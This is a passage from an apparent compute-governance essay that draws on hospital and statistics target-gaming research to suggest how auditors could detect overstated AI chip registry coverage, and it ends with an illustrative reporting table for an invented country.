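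Later work also finds an effect in this direction, though it looks smaller when measured differently. The Center for Global Development's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong* estimates that the payments led to a 5% overstatement of vaccination coverage across 41 African countries. It also finds that official school enrolment figures diverged from survey results after countries abolished school fees. In Kenya and Rwanda, two of the worst cases, this coincided with a switch to per-pupil government grants. A chip registry whose budget grew with the number of chips declared would create the same incentive to overstate. The simplest protection is to base payments only on independently verified chips and to keep declared chips out of the verified total.

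**Narrowed definitions.** Organizations can meet a target by moving cases outside it, as some New Zealand hospitals did. From 2009 the government wanted 95% of emergency patients to leave the emergency department within six hours. Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Gaming New Zealand’s Emergency Department Target*, studied four hospitals and found staff recording departures before patients had left, or moving patients to short-stay units where their time no longer counted. One hospital improved from 55.5% to 97.8%, but by 2012 about a quarter of its emergency patients had a recorded stay of only a few minutes. An agency tracking chips could do much the same by classifying awkward cases as "in transit" or "under repair" and excluding both from the total.

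The researchers found the gaming in the hospitals' own data. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about 10% would be expected to have a stay of exactly 360 minutes, the limit, but at one hospital 24% did. An auditor could look for similar bunching in compute records, such as many training runs declared at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP or a spike in scrapped chips in the last week before a report.

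Gaming increased after the hospitals had already made most of their real improvements, when further improvement was harder. If the same happens with chips, a rise in coverage from 90% to 95% deserves more scrutiny than one from 40% to 70%.

An agency could register the largest and most cooperative chip owners and stop there. Five American companies hold 71% of the world's capacity, so five agreements could get the agency most of the way to its target. It would leave until last the small resellers through whom chips are more likely to disappear. Hospitals can face a similar incentive. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) cites research on New York's published death rates for heart surgery, which found that such reporting gives hospitals a reason to turn away the most difficult patients. Setting a separate minimum for each type of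 owner, or for each country, would make it harder for the agency to rely on the easy cases.

Targets can still work. Bevan and Hamblin compared ambulance services across the UK, which all had the target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within eight minutes. Only England published a ranking to shame services that missed the target, and only England met it, though they also found some gaming there. *Beyond Targets*, a commentary on the New Zealand study, distinguishes the measure from the target, since hospitals need to know how long patients wait whether or not anyone sets a limit. But measurement alone may change little. Scottish hospitals received detailed reports on their results for years, without rankings, and rarely used them. It is probably better to keep the pressure to meet targets and remove the opportunity for gaming, which Tenbensel and colleagues trace to the lack of independent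 checks on the New Zealand hospitals' data.

### A model reporting table

A published coverage figure should come with enough information for a stranger to recalculate it. In the example below, an invented country's chip agency has a target of 90% verified coverage. The auditor made each chip's chance of selection proportional to its computing capacity, so the result applies to capacity in H100e and not just to the number of chips.

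| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Definition | All AI chips in the country that are subject to US export controls, in H100e. Includes chips in storage, in transit and under repair. A chip leaves the total only on export or with a recycler's certificate. |
| Total | 400,000 (range 350,000 to 480,000), estimated from customs and sales records |
| Reported by owners | 340,000, or 85% (71% to 97%) |
| Verified by sample | 970 of 1,000 declared chips found and tested, which implies about 330,000 H100e, or 82% (68% to 95%) |
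| Reported, by type of owner | Large operators: 277,000 of 280,000 (99%). All others: 63,000 of 120,000 (53%). |
| Not verified | About 70,000 H100e, enough for 10^26 FLOP in six weeks if all in one cluster |
| Date | Total and declarations as of 30 June 2027; unannounced checks during July 2027 |
| Auditor | National audit office, paid by parliament and not by the agency or the chip owners |
| Changes since last report | Same definition. Last year's total revised from 250,000 to 270,000, which lowers last year's reported coverage from 88% to 81%. |

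The agency has not shown that it met its target. Its best estimate is 82%, and although the range extends above 90%, a fair rule is to accept a claim only when the whole range is above the target. The row on types of owner shows that large operators have 3,000 undeclared H100e and all other owners have 57,000. Without that row, the agency might spend next year searching the large operators.
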